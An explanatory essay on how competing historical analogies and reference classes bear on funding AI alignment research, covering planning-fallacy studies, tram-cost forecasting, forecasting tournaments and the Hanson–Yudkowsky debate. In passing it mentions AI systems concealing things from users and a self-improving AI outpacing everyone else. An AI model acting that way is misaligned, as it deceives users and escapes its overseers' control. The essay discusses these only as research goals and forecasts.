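# Reference class tennis: when historical analogies disagree about concentrating research

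## The decision and the terms of the dispute

Reference class tennis is a dispute in which each side answers the other's set of past cases with a different set, and no shared rule decides between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the phrase in an argument about forecasting, according to *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong. The phrase fits much of the argument over how to fund AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend.

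A hypothetical foundation has £20 million for alignment research and expects no more for several years. One adviser recommends a single institute under one director, citing the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. His colleague recommends twenty unconnected grants. She cites neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems, which a few researchers kept developing through years when most of their field preferred other methods. He replies that the Apollo programme also put its people under one plan, and she offers molecular biology as a counterexample. After an hour they have raised several more cases, but the foundation is no closer to deciding how to spend the money.

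Both advisers in the example have real counterparts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes government-owned data centres under the highest security, and would compel the participating companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research. *The Neglected Approaches Approach*, from the company AE Studio, leans towards spreading research out. It lists ten neglected lines of work that its authors think are probably worth pursuing. One is to study how the human brain produces empathy and look for the same mechanisms in machines.

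### What the money would buy

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous number of internal settings until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The measure may fall short of what they wanted, and alignment researchers work on that gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the aim as AI that does what people want without causing damage along the way, and that people can still supervise and control.

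The approaches involve very different day-to-day work for researchers. The most familiar, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains systems on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the main system then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. This works only as far as people can judge the answers. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists RLHF under value learning, the attempt to teach a model the right objectives.

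Scalable oversight is meant for work that human reviewers cannot check directly, such as a proof too long for any of them. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers have made progress with such schemes in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

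Interpretability researchers instead look inside the trained system for the components that produce a given behaviour. Others would rather change what gets built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes work on separating a system's ability to predict from its agency, so that it could answer questions without pursuing aims in the world. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing such a system, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible.

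Nobody knows which of these will work. The same report calls alignment an open scientific problem, and *AI Risk Intro 2* finds no consensus in the field on how to tackle it, or even on which parts matter most. The range of approaches is also wider than these four examples suggest. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey, organises about 800 links, and its compilers say they spent only about two hours on each entry.

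The decision also depends on whether the approaches are alternatives or parts of one solution. If any one of them would be enough, the others are backups, and the funder has to decide how much to spend on backups. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes interpretability as a complement: researchers can use it to diagnose failures of RLHF, or to check whether training had the effect that developers intended. A funder who drops interpretability to put everything into RLHF therefore loses one way of checking RLHF. Putting everything into interpretability looks no safer, since the same survey warns that the resources that interpretability requires may grow faster than model capabilities, which could make a full understanding of future systems unattainable.

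### Four things a funder can concentrate

"Concentrate the effort" can mean at least four things. A funder can concentrate the goal by paying only for work towards one result. It can concentrate authority by letting one person or committee decide which work gets money and which stops. It can concentrate money and people by putting most of them into one programme or a few teams. And it can concentrate the technical approach by backing one method. Pluralism means funding several approaches chosen by people who decide independently, so it concerns both approach and authority.

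The economist Henry Ergas found all four together in government programmes. His *Does Technology Policy Matter?* compared technology policy in seven industrialized countries, using figures mostly from the early 1980s, and called concentration the dominant feature of "mission-oriented" research, which a government directs at a large national objective such as a weapons system. Agencies set the goals centrally, had wide discretion over projects, favoured a few technologies (aerospace, electronics, nuclear energy) and paid a few large firms.

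But the pattern did not hold when he examined each country separately. American agencies almost always experimented with alternative designs, at least early in a programme, because they had the money and enough qualified suppliers. French agencies had strong authority but less money, and usually could not. Central control did not determine how many technical approaches an agency tried, which depended a good deal on the size of its budget.

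Suppose the foundation uses its £20 million to set up an institute whose one goal is a reliable test for whether an AI system is concealing something from its users. One director controls the whole budget and employs forty researchers. She does not know which method will work, so she divides the researchers into four teams and has each try a different one. The institute has concentrated its goal, its authority, and its money and people, but it is pursuing four technical approaches.

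Now suppose the foundation splits the money among ten smaller foundations, each with its own board that chooses its own goals. All ten boards read the same exciting interpretability paper in the same month, and all ten fund interpretability. Although authority is about as dispersed as it could be, the technical approach is as concentrated as it would be under the strictest director, without anyone having decided that it should be.

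Real programmes also mix the four. The Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, has two goals according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It supports many technical approaches, and the 60 successful projects in the UK AI Security Institute's announcement span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Mia Glaese of OpenAI, which donated to the fund, said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

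Those teams may well work independently, but a single selection process, with expert reviewers and a moderation board, chose all of them. This matters more because the fund is large. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that it awarded over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Neither figure covers what AI companies spend on their own alignment staff, but a blind spot shared by the fund's reviewers could still shape a fair part of the research done outside those companies.

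The foundation's advisers may disagree less than they suppose. One adviser wants a single director, but that director could oversee four teams using four methods. The Foundation for American Innovation would likewise bring companies and computing facilities under government direction while also providing testbeds for academic researchers and other outside scientists.

### Reference classes and analogies

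A reference class is a set of past cases, chosen by a stated rule, whose outcomes are used to predict a new case, for example through their success rate. A historical analogy, such as one to the Manhattan Project, argues from one or a few past cases that resemble the new one, without using a frequency. People often give both the same name, although they are different kinds of argument.

For the foundation, a reference class might be every government research programme since 1940 that had a single technical goal and cost more than some fixed sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 programmes meet these criteria and 14 of them reached their goal on time. The foundation then has a starting estimate of 35 per cent for the chance that a similar programme would do the same, which it could not calculate from the Manhattan Project alone. A critic can check the list or object to the criteria.

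Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, distinguishes analogies from reference classes by the standards they must meet, since an analogy can rest on a small sample and weaker similarities. A stated rule for which cases to include is a further safeguard, because it brings in failures as well as successes, including forgotten programmes.

Closeness of fit is the hardest of these to judge. Yudkowsky's example in the LessWrong entry is that this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's far more than the invention of the Internet resembles the invention of agriculture. A rough test is whether the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. Alignment research probably does differ that much from past weapons programmes, because researchers can see whether a bomb explodes but have no comparably clear sign that an AI system is aligned.

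The distinction is one of degree, and more cases are not always better evidence. Forty programmes that have little in common with alignment research might be less useful to the foundation than three very similar ones, if three such cases exist.

Two more terms, the outside view and the inside view, come from the study of forecasting. A forecaster taking the outside view predicts a case from the outcomes of similar past cases and sets its details aside. One taking the inside view predicts it from a model of its own details and causes. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team designing an academic curriculum. The inside view estimates how long the work will take from the features of this curriculum and these designers, and the outside view from how long past teams took over similar ones. Experimenters have compared the two, though mostly on tasks with close precedents.

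People now use "outside view" for many other things. Kokotajlo listed examples he remembered from many conversations, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he recommended dropping the term. One reviewer of the essay thought this too strong, because people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and both remain useful concepts. Keeping to the narrow, original meaning avoids most of the confusion. In that sense, an adviser who cites one famous project is offering an analogy rather than taking the outside view, even if he feels that he is learning from experience.

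### Why the argument turns to history

People rely on historical analogies here largely because they lack better evidence. A funder who picks a strategy for alignment research this year may wait many years to learn whether it was a good one. Early results are of limited help, because methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. *AI Risk Intro 2* adds that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to deal with the problem until it is too late. This prediction would look weaker if misaligned systems began to cost their makers a lot of money early on. But even repeated losses would show only that something had gone wrong, not which other strategy would have done better.

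Governments also cannot make the decision both ways and compare the results. Foray (2024), in *The Public Research System and the Issue of Directionality*, follows the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in calling any government mission a "highly selected episode with no obvious counterfactual". Governments tend to launch such programmes in wars and crises, with unusual people and amounts of money, so comparing them with ordinary programmes mixes the effect of how they are organised with the effect of everything else.

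Foray cites work by the economists Kantor and Whalley, who found that NASA's spending on Apollo raised local economies about as much as typical government spending does. They detected no spread of technology from contractors to neighbouring firms. These findings do not show whether two competing programmes would have reached the Moon sooner.

COVID-19 vaccines raise the same difficulty. Foray doubts that a programme on the Manhattan or Apollo model would have produced them faster. Companies, start-ups, universities and public bodies developed them in a very decentralised way, and he thinks a single plan would have sacrificed the diversity and freedom to experiment on which the life sciences depend. He may well be right, but nobody ran the centralised programme, so the success of the vaccines cannot confirm his answer. It rests on a model of how drug research works, which is an inside view.

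A similar dispute arose in climate policy, where some experts wanted a new Manhattan or Apollo project against climate change. In *Public R&D and social challenges*, Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) replied that the original programmes each aimed at one technological capability and ended once they achieved it, and that the agency that paid for the technology was also its user. New climate technologies, by contrast, have to win over private buyers and compete with products that powerful interests defend.

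Foray and colleagues also complained that people in the debate showed little awareness of other programmes, and they gathered studies of defence, agricultural, health and energy research to fill the gap. This goes some way from analogy towards a reference class, but the three editors picked only a handful of programmes, and they did not claim that any was a perfect model.

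## The outside view and the inside view: what was tested

The outside view has worked in settings where people could look back on plenty of similar cases and eventually check the forecast against a clear outcome. Psychologists have tried it on student theses and essays, and planners have tried it on railways and trams. Some contestants also learned to use it in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community.

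### Two kinds of information

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction behind the inside and outside views in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) summarises it as a distinction between two kinds of information a person can use to predict how long a task will take. Singular information concerns the task itself, and distributional information concerns how long similar tasks took. A student planning an essay uses singular information when she counts her free afternoons, and distributional information when she remembers that her last four essays took a fortnight each. Most predictions should draw on both. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people tend to neglect distributional information, and called this "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction" (quoted in Friesdorf, 2020, *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*).

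One result, known as the planning fallacy, is that people confidently expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that treating each problem as unique leads decision makers into two opposite errors. They forecast too boldly because they rely on plans and scenarios, and they are too timid about risk because they judge each gamble alone, forgetting that gains and losses even out over many gambles. A funding committee could make the second error with twenty grants that each have a one in ten chance of a breakthrough. Considering them one at a time, it may reject them all as long shots, even though the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, if the chances are independent.

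*Taboo “Outside View”* quotes a passage in which Kahneman and Lovallo asked for past cases that are "similar in relevant respects" to the new one. Someone has to decide which respects are relevant, and they cannot determine that from the statistics.

Kahneman illustrated the two views with a story from his own career. He and several colleagues were writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making under uncertainty (*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, LessWrong). They knew more about forecasting errors than almost anyone. He asked each of them to write down how long the team would need to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. In McKinsey Quarterly's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, he recalls that the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

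He then asked Seymour, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams like theirs had done. Collins reports Seymour's answer in *The outside view*. About 40 per cent of those teams had never finished, and Seymour could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average, though moments earlier he had written down an estimate of about two years. The team delivered the textbook after eight years, and nobody ever used it.

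The outside view did very well here, but the story is weak evidence. The reference class consisted of whatever teams one man could remember, nobody wrote down how many there were, and people retell the story partly because it came out so neatly. It does show that Seymour had the relevant information all along and did not use it until somebody asked. Experiments can test whether most people do the same and whether asking them helps.

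### Theses, essays and a computer exercise

Buehler and colleagues ran five studies with university students. In the first, they telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, and fewer than half submitted by their worst-case date. The averages exclude four students who still had not submitted two semesters later.

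The next three studies also compared predictions with outcomes. Some of these averages likewise cover only the tasks that students finished.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Academic project chosen by the student | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Other project, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
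| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| Computer exercise, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |
| Computer exercise, after recalling past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38.1% |
| Computer exercise, after linking past work to the new task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% |

The students were wrong about how long their theses would take on average, and their predictions were a poor guide to when they would finish. But the predictions were a decent guide to the order in which they would finish. Students who expected to take longer generally did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77.

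The study in which students thought aloud suggests why. On average, 71 per cent of what they said was about their plans for the project and how it would go. Only 3 per cent was about problems that might come up, and 7 per cent was about their own past projects. When asked to explain an earlier failure to finish on time, they blamed more temporary and specific causes than they did for a friend's failure. A student who blames a broken printer for finishing late last time has no reason to expect to be late again.

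In the computer exercise, Buehler and colleagues tested a remedy on 123 students, who were given a tutorial that took about an hour and a deadline one or two weeks away. The students were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, the second group recalled how close to the deadline they usually completed such work. The third group also recalled this, then worked out the finishing date it implied for the tutorial and described a plausible way they might end up finishing then.

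Recalling the past made no clear difference by itself. Linking it to the new task removed almost all of the average bias, but individual predictions were no more accurate. They missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the group with no prompt. Some students had become too pessimistic while others remained too optimistic, so their errors cancelled out. This is more useful to someone who runs a hundred projects and wants an accurate total than to a foundation with one decision to make.

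The students would also have predicted badly from their own records. They said they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, or around day 12.7 when they had two weeks. Across the three groups, students with two weeks predicted 7.9 days and took 9.1. Predicting day 12.7 would have been off by an average of 3.6 days, three times their actual error. Buehler and colleagues did not know why the students finished so much earlier than usual, but the old assignments were a worse match for the new one than they appeared.

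In the last study, other students predicted when members of the group with no prompt would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, when the true figure was 6.8. They overestimated the time, whereas the group members had underestimated it, and they were no more accurate. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* advises asking an experienced outsider, because such people are often much more accurate than the planners. This result qualifies that advice, though the observers were fellow students, and real experience might have helped them. Yudkowsky also restricts the advice to work that broadly resembles a class of earlier projects.

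An often-cited essay study seems to support the outside view more clearly. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, finished one day before it, and said that one day before was normal for them. Jones, commenting on LessWrong, objected that the deadline itself forces students to finish. If the faculty had announced a week's extension, most of them would probably have taken the extra week, so their record is weak evidence of how long an essay takes. The computer exercise supports his objection. The same hour of work took 4.3 days with a one-week deadline and 9.1 days with a two-week one. A reference class can predict well for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of the task, and may fail once those reasons change.

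The planning fallacy also does not appear in every study. Pychyl, Morin and Salmon (2000), in *Procrastination and the Planning Fallacy*, compared students' plans for exam preparation with logs of what they did, and found no optimistic bias overall. The study had only 32 students, so it limits the claim that people plan too optimistically but does not overturn it.

### Forecasting the cost of a tram line

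Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the outside view into a procedure for planners called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the procedure in 2005 and that it was first used in project management on Edinburgh's Tram Line 2.

The procedure is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a city's planners estimate that a tram line will cost £200 million.

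1. They choose a reference class, such as urban rail projects that builders have completed and for which records give both the original estimate and the final cost.
2. For each project they divide the final cost by the estimate, and they sort the results. In this example, half the projects overran by 30 per cent or less, and four-fifths overran by 60 per cent or less.
3. They decide where the new line belongs in this distribution. Without strong evidence that it is unusual, they treat it as an ordinary member.
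4. They raise the estimate according to how much risk the city will accept. A budget of £260 million gives an even chance of being enough, and £320 million gives a chance of 80 per cent.

*Planning for the planning fallacy* distinguishes two versions of the outside view. Kahneman and Lovallo would compare the particular project with the distribution for its class. Flyvbjerg's version is simpler and uses the gap between predicted and actual costs across a large sample of projects.

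The second step uses figures from real projects. The builders of the Channel Tunnel predicted a cost of £4.9 billion, and by 1994, according to Buehler and colleagues, the expected cost was at least £10 billion, a ratio of about 2. The Sydney Opera House was originally estimated at $7 million, and a scaled-down version opened at $102 million, a ratio of nearly 15. A class made up of these two projects would be nearly useless for forecasting the cost of a tram line, because Buehler and colleagues chose them for their introduction as notorious disasters. They would not have chosen an ordinary tram line that ran 10 per cent over budget. Choosing only famous successes would bias the class in the opposite direction.

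Promoters of a project sometimes give low estimates on purpose to get it approved. The procedure's correction is based on past overruns, so it accounts for both honest optimism and deliberate understatement, and the city does not have to find out which one produced the estimate.

Planners have kept using the method. Edinburgh's council later commissioned Oxford Global Projects to forecast the cost and schedule risk of extending the tram from York Place to Newhaven. But Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and limits even as its use spreads. A proper test would forecast the costs of many projects both with and without the method, then compare both sets of forecasts with the final costs.

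Friesdorf tested something closer to this on people's personal projects. In her first two studies, with 322 participants, people on average believed they tended to finish slightly later than they predicted. This belief did not make them less optimistic about their current project. In four more studies, with 1,425 participants, she had people use a version of reference class forecasting based on their own past projects. Their predictions were less biased in three of the four.

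### Training forecasters to use comparisons

All of this concerns tasks that people repeat. International politics is a harder test because many of its events look unique. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed four tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The researchers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, one of five competing university teams, as did the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Each year contestants chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date, and gave probabilities that they could revise until the answer was known.

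The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened. If she gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it happens, she scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If she had said 50 per cent, she would have scored 0.5. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 2.

Some contestants, chosen at random, received less than an hour of training, and the others received none. The training taught them to look for reference classes and to start from how often the event had happened in similar situations. It also covered averaging several estimates, revising forecasts as news came in, and common biases. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones by 6 to 12 per cent in every tournament.

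This is good evidence that the training as a whole worked, but it cannot show how much the comparison classes contributed. In the first year the researchers also tried a course much closer to an inside view, which taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes at work and imagine the best and worst cases. It improved scores by 11 per cent, against 10 per cent for the course with comparison classes, and the two groups did not differ in accuracy.

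In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues looked at the individual principles. Trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which ones they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts whose explanations cited comparison classes had an average score of 0.17 after adjusting for question difficulty, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with ticked explanations and 0.49 for the untrained group. No other principle was as strongly linked to better (lower) scores.

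Forecasters chose when to tick the box, so the better ones may simply have used comparison classes more. Such correlations can be very misleading. In the same data, explanations that mentioned reviewing past mistakes went with much worse scores, probably because people review their mistakes after bad forecasts. Comparison classes also appeared in fewer than one in ten of the trained group's explanations. Chang and colleagues thought it would go too far to say that the other principles played no role.

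They did conclude that comparison classes help even with events that sceptics call unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. This seems reasonable because, although no country had left the eurozone, governments had defaulted, abandoned currency pegs and struck last-minute deals with creditors many times. The forecasters also had a safeguard that a research funder lacks. Their questions closed within the year, so a forecaster who kept choosing poor comparisons would see it in her scores.

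### What carries over to research programmes

The outside view succeeded when forecasters had many past cases, measured the outcomes in the same way, and faced a new case that differed from the old ones no more than the old ones differed from each other. The outcomes were clear-cut, such as the date a thesis was finished, the final cost of a tram line, or whether a missile test happened. The last condition can fail even for a small task. In the computer exercise, one short assignment turned out not to match the students' earlier ones.

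A funder of alignment research would want a reference class of research programmes that aimed at something new. The number of cases is probably the smallest difficulty, since governments and foundations have paid for a great many research programmes, and a patient historian could assemble forty or more. But the list shrinks each time the funder restricts it, whether to programmes with a comparable goal, budget or degree of uncertainty, and after a few restrictions only the famous programmes may be left.

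Measuring the outcomes is harder. Kahneman's team finished their textbook, but nobody used it, so the project counts as a success or a failure depending on which outcome is measured. Research programmes often raise this problem, because some miss their goal but produce something valuable along the way, and others meet a goal that no longer matters. Two honest people could therefore get quite different success rates from the same forty programmes.

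Similarity is the least certain of the three. A novel programme can still have a reference class, because programmes that attempt something new have at least that in common. Buehler and colleagues mention that new technologies often prove far more complex and expensive than their advocates expected. If a prospective director tells the foundation that her institute will have a working test for deception in three years, the foundation has good reason to expect it to take longer. This expectation is an outside view, based on the kind of evidence these studies provide.

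The experiments and tournaments tested predictions of how a given plan or event would turn out. They don't show whether the foundation should set up the institute or make the twenty grants. Even complete data on how late single-director institutes run would cover only one of those options. To compare them, the foundation needs success rates for both ways of organising research, from programmes with goals of similar difficulty.

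In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) suggest using Bayesian methods when no reference class exists. People state a probability based on whatever evidence they have. The paper's example is the chance of war with North Korea. The foundation could estimate probabilities for each of its plans in the same way and revise them as results arrive. These estimates would make disagreements between its advisers easier to see, but would lack the track record of a reference class.

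### Whether to keep the term

*Taboo “Outside View”* opens with someone's argument that, because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, any attempt to understand one must use outside-view considerations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can, and a takeoff is a rapid rise in its abilities. Kokotajlo thought the argument was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

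After reading the research on forecasting, he once urged people to use the outside view far more than came naturally. He changed his mind because the term had spread to methods that the research never tested. His list of things people call the outside view includes averaging several methods with intuitive weights and shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias. His list for the inside view includes having any model at all, trusting the few people one most respects, and imagining a scenario in detail. Extrapolating a trend is on the outside-view list, but it counts as the inside view if someone argues for using that particular trend. A forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when transformative AI will arrive is on both lists.

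Kokotajlo's main complaint is that people trust these other methods because of reference class forecasting's good reputation. Suppose a forecaster says that people in her circle tend to expect advanced AI too soon, so she moves her own estimate later and calls this taking the outside view. She decides how far to move it by intuition, and she ignores biases that might point the other way. Flyvbjerg's planners, by contrast, get the size of their correction from records of past projects. Kokotajlo also denies that the tournaments support the common practice of combining inside and outside views using intuitive weights. He wants people to say "analogy", "trend" or "wild guess" when that is what they mean.

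Alex Altair, who reviewed the essay, agreed with much of its advice but not with banning the term "outside view". He understands tabooing a word as setting it aside for a while and recalling why the concept was needed, and he finds that remembering the outside view often improves his judgements. He would rather ask people what they mean by the term. Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but stood by his own.

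Another reader made the best case for keeping the distinction, arguing that the items on the outside list are ways of looking for patterns and those on the inside list are ways of looking for mechanisms. In this reader's view, labelling an argument as one or the other helps people keep track of its purpose, without implying that outside views have science behind them. The reader agreed that calling the economist Robin Hanson's comparison of AI with the arrival of farming and industry an "outside view" had made it seem stronger than it was.

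That seems right, and it helps in assessing the arguments of the foundation's advisers. The one who favours twenty grants says scattered researchers keep good ideas alive when most of their field has given up on them. This is a claim about a mechanism, and she could support it with evidence about how researchers choose their problems and who pays them when their work is unpopular. Her colleague says single-director programmes usually reach their goals. That is a claim about a pattern, so he needs a count of such programmes, and so far he has named two.

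## What reference class tennis is and why more cases do not end it

Suppose the adviser who wants a single institute finds that 14 of 40 programmes with one technical goal reached it on time. His colleague can accept every case he counted and answer with her own count of research programmes in fields where nobody knew at the start which method would work. He then has to argue that his list is the right one for alignment research, and adding ten more programmes to it won't help him do that. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty in 2005 while arguing about when AI would arrive, and philosophers had described it more than a century earlier.

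### How the phrase arose

Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing Kahneman and Lovallo's paper on bold forecasts on the extropy-chat mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no one could take an outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. The outside view needs data that come close to repeated draws from one unchanging process. Analogies fall well short of that, and he thought people tend to pick them after deciding what the answer should be.

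Hanson had still suggested a class. A researcher could collect every prediction of an event that the predictor said was unlike anything before it, then work out how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson already had a good idea of what such data would show when he chose the class. He asked why Hanson didn't use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled the cases either, so Hanson would have to decide for himself what counted. Kahneman's textbook team, by contrast, had an obvious class and an expert to ask. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who goes looking for cases to support a thesis is arguing by analogy, even if they present the argument as statistics.

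In a reply the same day, also titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) called this far more restrictive than anything in the paper, which warned against finding excuses not to take an outside view. Hanson agreed that a forecaster who drops cases because of their effect on the answer may bias it. But he thought inside views were so often bad that even a crude outside view was typically a big improvement, just as simple linear formulas often beat experts' intuitions. This comparison supports him only in part, because researchers could show that the formulas won by checking many predictions of one kind against their outcomes, and neither man had such a record for predictions about AI.

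In November 2009 Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for this pattern in the first comment under *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous taw. Taw liked the idea that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong, so an outsider can often judge a dispute by finding out who is mainstream. But taw recognised that people may disagree about the class. Someone who counts climate researchers as mainstream scientists has good reason to believe them. A sceptic could count them among scientists who work on politically charged subjects, and start from a different success rate.

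Yudkowsky commented that a remarkable number of disputes between would-be rationalists end in reference class tennis. He suspected that beliefs come partly from intuitions people cannot inspect, and that people try to share these intuitions by pointing to cases that look similar. He usually studied the thing itself instead. Another reader answered that this is sometimes too difficult or requires too many resources, giving the example of a sixteen-year-old in a chemistry lesson who has to take the number of protons in a gold atom on authority.

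In a second post, on the "unclassreferenceable", taw applied the method to two beliefs that were popular on LessWrong. One was cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. taw put it in the class of things that promise eternal or very long life, and gave that class a success rate of zero. A reader proposed a different class for it, technologies that let people recover from what used to count as irreversible death, such as heart transplants and CPR. Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism itself in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, also gave that class a success rate of zero, and told taw to make the next move.

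### One event and three forecasts

The other belief was that AI would transform the world, and by March 2010 Yudkowsky had used it to explain what was wrong with reference class tennis. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* is about an AI that improves its own design, then uses the better design to make further improvements. Three people put this event in different reference classes.

| Who chose the class | Past cases | Forecast |
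|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil | Nothing of the kind will happen |
| Hanson | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The whole economy will start to grow much faster |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the start of human design | Anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look absurdly cautious |

Hanson's class has the most numerical support. According to his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy took 58 years to double at first and now takes about 15. Each kind of growth was faster than the one before, by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 57. If another jump of similar size came next, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Yudkowsky reports Hanson's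 forecast as one to two weeks, so Hanson presumably used more than these ratios. The quantity that doubles also changes, from brain size to population to economic output. One commenter called the extrapolation numerology, because there is no physical reason why the next jump must resemble the last three.

Yudkowsky complained that whatever happens, one of the classes will look obviously right afterwards. If a single AI improves itself and leaves everyone else behind, as he predicted, people will say the event was like the origin of life and unlike the invention of agriculture. If growth speeds up across the whole economy, they will say the opposite, and if nothing happens, they will say it was one more failed prophecy.

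Each verdict would sound convincing because self-improving AI has something in common with all three classes. People predict that it will bring a new world, as prophets did. It might speed up economic growth, as farming did, and it would be a new kind of designer, as humans once were. Once people know the outcome, they can pick the shared feature that went with it and call that feature essential. Beforehand they don't have the outcome to guide them, and a single event cannot provide the series of scores that tournament forecasters learned from.

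Extra cases would make the three forecasts more precise without bringing them closer together. Suppose taw had counted 20 prophecies of a new world and all 20 had failed. A statistician's rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 3 divided by the number of cases, here 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. After 500 failures the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. But applying that limit to AI assumes that AI belongs with the prophecies, which Hanson and Yudkowsky would deny, and counting more failed prophecies would not help taw decide whether it does.

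Yudkowsky contrasted this with a student who planned to finish her last three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, and finished them one, one and two days early. She now plans to finish the next one eight days early. Her friends can ignore her explanation of why this time is different, predict that she will finish one day early, and offer her a bet. They know a lot about how she works, and the next assignment is probably much like the last three. Someone who has only Hanson's growth rates knows far less about AI than they know about her, and experiments on homework cannot show that he should ignore every other argument.

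He advised dropping the labels "inside view" and "outside view", listing the bare facts, and seeing how much can be inferred from them about the new case. The foundation's first adviser would be left with two facts, that one project built a bomb and another landed people on the Moon. These are not nearly enough to conclude that an institute under one director will find a reliable test for deception in AI systems.

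### Hanson's defence

In the title of his post, Yudkowsky accuses people of using the outside view to halt a conversation. His main example was a June 2008 post by Hanson, who claimed that people keep taking inside views even after others warn them, partly because this shows off what they know. Hanson told readers to expect excuses for treating the next jump in growth as an exception, and to keep "a wary open mind".

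Hanson replied in the comments on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that the charge was unfair, since he had spent far more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments and had offered many arguments of his own besides the growth figures. He also saw the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, and thought the important difference was the kind of abstraction a forecaster uses, meaning a general concept such as "farming" or "intelligence" that groups particular things. Outside views tend to use concepts that describe surface features and have proved useful in many settings. Inside views use concepts about internal workings and join them in longer chains of inference.

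A longer chain of reasoning is less likely to hold because each step adds a chance of error. If an argument has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Hanson's main criticism, though, was of the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving". He asked Yudkowsky to explain what detail they leave out, why he could safely leave it out, and how earlier forecasters who relied on the same concepts had fared.

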